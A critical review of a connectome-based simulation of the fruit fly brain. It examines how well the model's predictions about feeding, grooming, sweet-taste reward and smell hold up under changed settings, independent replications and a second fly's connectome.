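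aBN2 also receives touch signals from elsewhere. Calle-Schuler and colleagues traced the neurons attached to the bristles on the fly's head and found that those on the antennae connect to two of the three aBN2 neurons. The third receives input from bristles on the eyes and the lower part of the head. The 2024 simulation activated only Johnston's organ, so it covers only part of the input that can reach the grooming circuit.

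In the grooming circuit, Shiu and colleagues tested only whether aBN1 responds to each group of sensory neurons. They did not measure grooming behaviour. The evidence that these neurons make flies groom comes from the 2015 and 2020 studies.

### Sweet taste and reward

Kevin Christie and colleagues used the model to study how a sweet taste becomes a reward that a fly can learn from. *Current Biology* published their work in 2026, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Fruit Fly Neurons Explain When Food Feels Rewarding* (2026). An earlier version appeared in 2025 as *From perception to valence*.

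Christie and colleagues screened 241 fly lines for neurons whose activation flies seek out or avoid. This screen, not the model, led them to the focus of their study, a pair of neurons called fox in the part of the brain that receives taste signals. Flies preferred places where light switched these neurons on, and they ate more when the neurons were active.

In the wiring diagram, 11 pairs of intermediate neurons link fox neurons to a group of dopamine neurons that helps flies form memories of rewards. Three of these pairs contact the dopamine neurons directly, and the other eight are one step further away.

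Christie and colleagues simulated sweet taste and counted how many of these dopamine neurons fired. To let activity spread further, they set $W_{\text{syn}}$ between 0.37 and 0.39 mV, 35 to 42 per cent above the value Shiu and colleagues chose for feeding. Silencing the fox neurons almost completely stopped the dopamine neurons from firing. With $W_{\text{syn}}$ at 0.39 mV, silencing one type of intermediate neuron, CB0233, also blocked the dopamine neurons' response.

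The team predicted from these simulations that fox neurons activate the dopamine neurons, and that flies need both fox and CB0233 to learn from a sweet taste. They tested the first prediction in dissected brains by switching on the fox neurons with light and recording from the dopamine neurons. In all three fly lines they tried (7 to 13 recordings each), the dopamine neurons responded in regions known to be important for learning about sugar.

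To test the second prediction, the team exposed groups of flies to an odour for a minute while light activated their sweet-sensing neurons, then to a different odour without the light. A minute later, the flies could choose between the two odours. Flies normally preferred the odour they had smelled during the activation, but blocking either fox or CB0233 weakened this preference. In another experiment, the team used fox activation as the reward. The flies learned from it unless the team blocked the dopamine neurons.

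The experiments support a pathway from fox neurons to dopamine neurons, but they are weaker evidence for the model than they might seem, because the wiring diagram alone suggested that fox could activate the dopamine neurons. The prediction about CB0233 is more specific, since CB0233 receives only 7 per cent of fox's output. But blocking CB0233 also reduced the extra eating that sweet-sensing neurons cause, whereas blocking the dopamine neurons left fox-driven eating unchanged. CB0233 therefore probably does more than pass a reward signal to the dopamine neurons, and its effect on learning may not depend entirely on that connection.

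The team also never measured the dopamine neurons' response to sweet taste with fox silenced, which is what they had simulated. Their description of the simulation is inconsistent. The main text mentions activating only the sweet-sensing neurons, but a figure legend includes taste interneurons. Activating those interneurons directly would make it easier for the signal to reach fox.

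## Re-running the model with other settings and other brain maps

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experimental results, and 91 per cent agreed. Nearly two-thirds of the 164 came from the screen of 106 cell types. Without the screen, agreement was 84 per cent. These percentages are consistent with about 150 correct predictions, 101 of the 106 in the screen and 49 of the other 58.

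The 84 per cent is more informative, because always predicting "no extension" would score 87 per cent in the screen. But most of the 58 comparisons probably use results that the team already had when it built the model, since the paper describes only about twenty new comparisons with living flies outside the screen.

A higher figure, 95 per cent, appeared in 2026, when Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, presented a simulated fly in a virtual body. Human Progress quotes the figure from *The Innermost Loop*, the newsletter of Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, which gives it as the 2024 model's accuracy in predicting motor behaviour. It matches the model's score in the screen alone. Eon's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), gives no accuracy figure. In a TechYes article, a critic named Bates complains that the account also leaves a 91 per cent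 figure unexplained. That number equals the 2024 paper's overall score for a brain model without a body.

### Changing the settings

To check that the wiring matters, Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection weights while keeping their overall distribution the same. With the sugar neurons firing at 100 Hz, MN9 fired in every simulation with the real weights but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled weights.

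So MN9's response depends on where the strong connections are. But this is an easy test to pass. Strong connections are rare, and a shuffle across the whole brain leaves the sugar neurons with mostly weak ones, so the signal is likely to die out within a step or two. The result can't show that the model has the right neurons on the route to MN9. A better control for that would keep the taste pathway about as strong as it is and shuffle only the partners within it.

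The team also varied $W_{\text{syn}}$ by 30 per cent and the strength of inhibition relative to excitation by 50 per cent, then scored all 164 predictions again.

| Change to the model | Predictions that stayed the same | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 91% |
| $W_{\text{syn}}$ 30% lower | 90% | 85% |
| $W_{\text{syn}}$ 30% higher | 95% | 88% |
| Inhibition 50% weaker | 95% | 88% |
| Inhibition 50% stronger | 96% | 89% |

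Shiu and colleagues conclude that the model is robust to these changes. The percentages support that less strongly than they appear to, because so many of the 164 predictions are from the screen and say that a cell type would not drive MN9. Suppose a change stopped every cell type in the screen from driving MN9. The model would lose its ten hits and its one false alarm, but if nothing else changed, it would still score 141 out of 164, or 86 per cent, and 93 per cent of its predictions would stay the same. The overall score can't show that the real changes were milder than this, but they probably were, since six cell types still drove MN9 in the model when the team activated them at only 10 Hz.

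When the team changed $W_{\text{syn}}$, they also adjusted the sensory neurons' firing to compensate. Even so, the lower value made water neurons much worse at activating MN9.

Shiu and his colleagues did not vary the resting voltage or the threshold, because changing $W_{\text{syn}}$ has essentially the same effect as changing the distance between the two. They also left the membrane time constant and the delays alone, reasoning that these mostly raise or lower firing rates everywhere. Every check altered all neurons, or all inhibitory connections, by the same factor, so none tested how much the differences between real neurons matter.

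The model is much more sensitive to whether glutamate is treated as inhibitory or excitatory. When Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory, bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed MN9, and the false positive rate in the screen rose from 1 per cent to 16 per cent, or from one cell type to about 15. The Ir94e prediction, the clearest new one about feeding, therefore depends on an assumption that the team took from recordings in the smell system. The prediction held in living flies, which is some evidence that the assumption also holds in the taste system. However, the team compared only the two extremes, with glutamate either always inhibitory or always excitatory.

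### Overlap between tastes

In the simulations by Shiu and colleagues, sugar and water activated many of the same neurons, while sugar and bitter shared almost none. In *Connectomic analysis of taste circuits in Drosophila*, Walker, Peña-Garcia and Devineni looked for the same overlap in the wiring. They traced connections from the four classes of taste neuron to second-order neurons, which receive synapses directly from taste neurons, and then to third-order neurons, which receive synapses from second-order neurons.

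| Overlap with sugar | Second-order neurons in the wiring | Third-order neurons in the wiring | Neurons that fire in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 28 of 76 (37%) | 39% of 515 | 250 of 377 (66%) |
| Bitter | little or none | 25% of 515 | 2 of 377 (under 1%) |
| Ir94e | little or none | 13% of 515 | 30 of 377 (8%) |

A quarter of the third-order sugar neurons also receive bitter signals, yet only two neurons in the simulation responded to both sugar and bitter. The two results are compatible because a neuron counts as responding in the simulation only if it fires, and much of the bitter pathway is inhibitory. Within the brain's main taste region, 73 per cent of the output connections from second-order bitter neurons are inhibitory, as are 81 per cent of those from second-order Ir94e neurons. For second-order sugar and water neurons, the share is about half.

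Walker and colleagues also ran the model with its default settings, and the results fit this explanation. At the highest stimulation rate, 28 to 33 per cent of the third-order sugar and water neurons fired, but only 3 to 6 per cent of the third-order bitter and Ir94e neurons did.

Walker and colleagues left out seven neurons that Shiu's team had counted as Ir94e neurons, because their shape differed from the rest, and kept nine. They did not report whether the nine alone suppress MN9, the effect Shiu's model had predicted for Ir94e neurons. At the highest stimulation rates, the nine activated more than 7,000 neurons, about 6 per cent of the brain, while the other tastes each activated less than 1 per cent. Nine taste neurons are unlikely to do this in a living fly. More likely, strong input can set off runaway excitation in the model.

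### Removing weak connections

Asis, who wanted to add learning to the model, first checked a modified copy against 13 results from the 2024 paper. The copy used a later release of FlyWire, dropped every connection with fewer than five synapses, and reversed the sign of 44 neurons in the antennal lobe, the first relay for smell. It reproduced eight results fully, three partly and two not at all.

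Asis could not explain one of the two failures. The other probably comes from dropping the weak connections, which reduces the response to weak sugar input. Dropping them is reasonable, since FlyWire suggests a five-synapse threshold to exclude false positives. The original model includes them all, so its response to weak sugar input seems to rely partly on the connections most likely to be errors.

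Asis also ran five of the 13 checks with the original connections and signs, and four passed. The fifth failed because a motor neuron's firing rate dropped by 5.2 Hz, more than the 2 Hz Asis had allowed. Repeated runs at those input rates differed by 4 to 6 Hz, so this looks like noise. All 13 checks compare one simulation with another, so they can show whether a result holds when the settings change, but they add no evidence from flies.

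The more serious discrepancy concerns the fox neurons. In the simulation by Christie and colleagues, sweet taste activated roughly 200 of the 307 dopamine neurons in the reward group, and the response depended on fox. When Asis repeated their procedure with the same synaptic weights, at most 17 responded, or 14 without the weak connections. Silencing fox did not lower the number, and Asis suspects that the few responses came from brain-wide bursts of activity.

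Asis cautions that the two simulations may differ in a setting that Christie and colleagues did not specify, such as the minimum number of synapses per connection. The failure doesn't affect their experiments in living flies, but it does mean that the simulated fox result is fragile. The weights involved were also outside the range that Shiu and colleagues had checked, which ended at about 0.36 mV.

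### The same settings on another fly's wiring

All of these simulations use the brain of one fly. Minnick and colleagues moved the model to BANC, a connectome of the brain and nerve cord of a different adult female. Their version has 172,433 neurons and keeps every parameter at its published value, including $W_{\text{syn}}$. They chose 15 pathways with a known role in behaviour and wrote down the criterion for each test before running it. Seven pathways met every criterion.

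Sugar was barely one of the seven. MN9 fired at only 1.9 Hz when the sugar neurons fired at 200 Hz, and it stayed silent when they fired at 100 Hz or below. In FlyWire, sugar neurons firing at 100 Hz drive MN9 strongly, because Shiu and colleagues tuned $W_{\text{syn}}$ to produce that response.

| Input to the BANC model | MN9 firing rate |
|---|---|
| Sugar at 200 Hz | 1.9 Hz |
| Sugar with bitter at 100 Hz | 0.76 Hz |
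| Sugar with bitter at 200 Hz | 0.02 Hz |
| Sugar with Ir94e at 100 or 200 Hz | 0 Hz |
| Sugar with water at 100 or 200 Hz | 2.6 or 2.4 Hz |
| Water alone | 0 Hz |

The suppression by bitter and Ir94e neurons is the best result here. Minnick and colleagues had expected it to fail, because the shortest bitter route to MN9 is mostly excitatory. They also scrambled only the outgoing connections of the bitter or the Ir94e neurons, a kind of narrow control that the 2024 paper lacked. After scrambling, with either class at 100 Hz, MN9's firing recovered to 1.9 Hz for bitter and 1.4 Hz for Ir94e, so the suppression depends on which neurons these two classes contact.

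The more specific prediction, that Ir94e neurons suppress feeding less completely than bitter neurons do, did not hold in BANC, where the Ir94e neurons were at least as effective. But this is a poor test of the difference, because a motor neuron that starts at 1.9 Hz is easy to silence.

Minnick and colleagues then gave every neuron random background input, which the original model lacks. With 2 Hz of background input, the sugar response fell to 0.35 Hz and no longer met their criterion. Other pathways were less affected. For example, neurons that detect approaching objects still drove the giant fibre, a descending neuron that triggers escape, at background rates of up to 10 Hz.

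BANC includes the nerve cord, so, unlike FlyWire, it can also be used to test whether signals from a descending neuron reach the motor neurons of the correct legs. DNg12 is a type of descending neuron that commands grooming of the front of the body. Activating it made the front-leg motor neurons fire at 24.6 Hz and left those of the middle and hind legs almost silent, as expected for a movement that flies make with their front legs. The result held with a 20 Hz background. The test does not show whether the legs would make grooming movements. It also does not involve aBN1 or the other neurons of the antennal circuit, so it does not test the earlier grooming predictions.

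### Is the weakness in the model or in the map?

The weak response to sugar and the failure with water are probably due in large part to the new map. BANC has about 36 million synapses for its 172,000 neurons, or roughly 210 per neuron, compared with about 360 in FlyWire. The BANC team warns that its software misses some classes of connection. For each Kenyon cell, a type of neuron that represents odours, the software finds only about 37 outgoing links, compared with about 200 in an earlier whole-brain map.

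In this model, losing 40 per cent of the synapses in a connection has the same effect as lowering $W_{\text{syn}}$ by 40 per cent. Shiu and colleagues had already found that a 30 per cent cut badly weakens the water pathway in FlyWire, and the same pathway failed completely in BANC. Missing synapses could therefore explain the failure, but the average loss may not apply to the taste neurons, and the two flies may also differ in their real wiring. A simple test would be to raise $W_{\text{syn}}$ in BANC until sugar drives MN9 as it does in FlyWire, and then test water again. Minnick and colleagues chose not to tune the model this way because they wanted to see what the wiring does by itself.

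Even if that worked, the model would still be limited, because $W_{\text{syn}}$ also has to compensate for how many synapses the software detects, so a value that suits one map may not suit the next.

Smell points more clearly to a fault in the model, because the same problem appears with both maps. In FlyWire, Asis found that different odours activated almost identical sets of neurons in the antennal lobe. In BANC, an odour activated 68 per cent of the Kenyon cells, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in living flies, and the activity continued after the input stopped. Both studies attribute the problem to excitatory neurons within the antennal lobe. In a real fly, these neurons pass much of their excitation through electrical connections. The model omits those connections and treats each of the neurons' chemical synapses as full-strength excitation.

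Both studies had to correct this by hand. Asis reversed the sign of these neurons and then multiplied the connections onto the Kenyon cells by eight. Minnick and colleagues cut the neurons' output to 15 per cent, which lowered the share of active Kenyon cells to about 6 per cent. So the settings that work for taste and grooming do not work everywhere in the brain.

The reason the sugar response disappears under background activity is less clear. Background input also activates inhibitory neurons, which may silence a pathway that was already weak. Running the same test in FlyWire, where the sugar response is strong, would show whether the model's feeding results depend on the absence of background activity.

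### Simulated flies in virtual bodies

The virtual flies of 2026 do not test the predictions about feeding and grooming, because much of their behaviour comes from parts that people added to the brain model. Eon Systems chose by hand how a few descending neurons and MN9 control the body, and used controllers already trained to imitate a fly's movements. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter that a random network connected to the body the same way might also produce a walking fly, and Shiu did not entirely disagree. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined later demonstrations of this kind and found that most of those with available source code did not show a full loop from sensation to movement.

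Minnick and colleagues compared real and scrambled wiring in a virtual body. The fly with real wiring reached 95 per cent of the odour sources, and the one with scrambled wiring reached 18 per cent. But the experiment tested finding odours rather than feeding or grooming, and a hand-written rule calculated which way the fly should turn.
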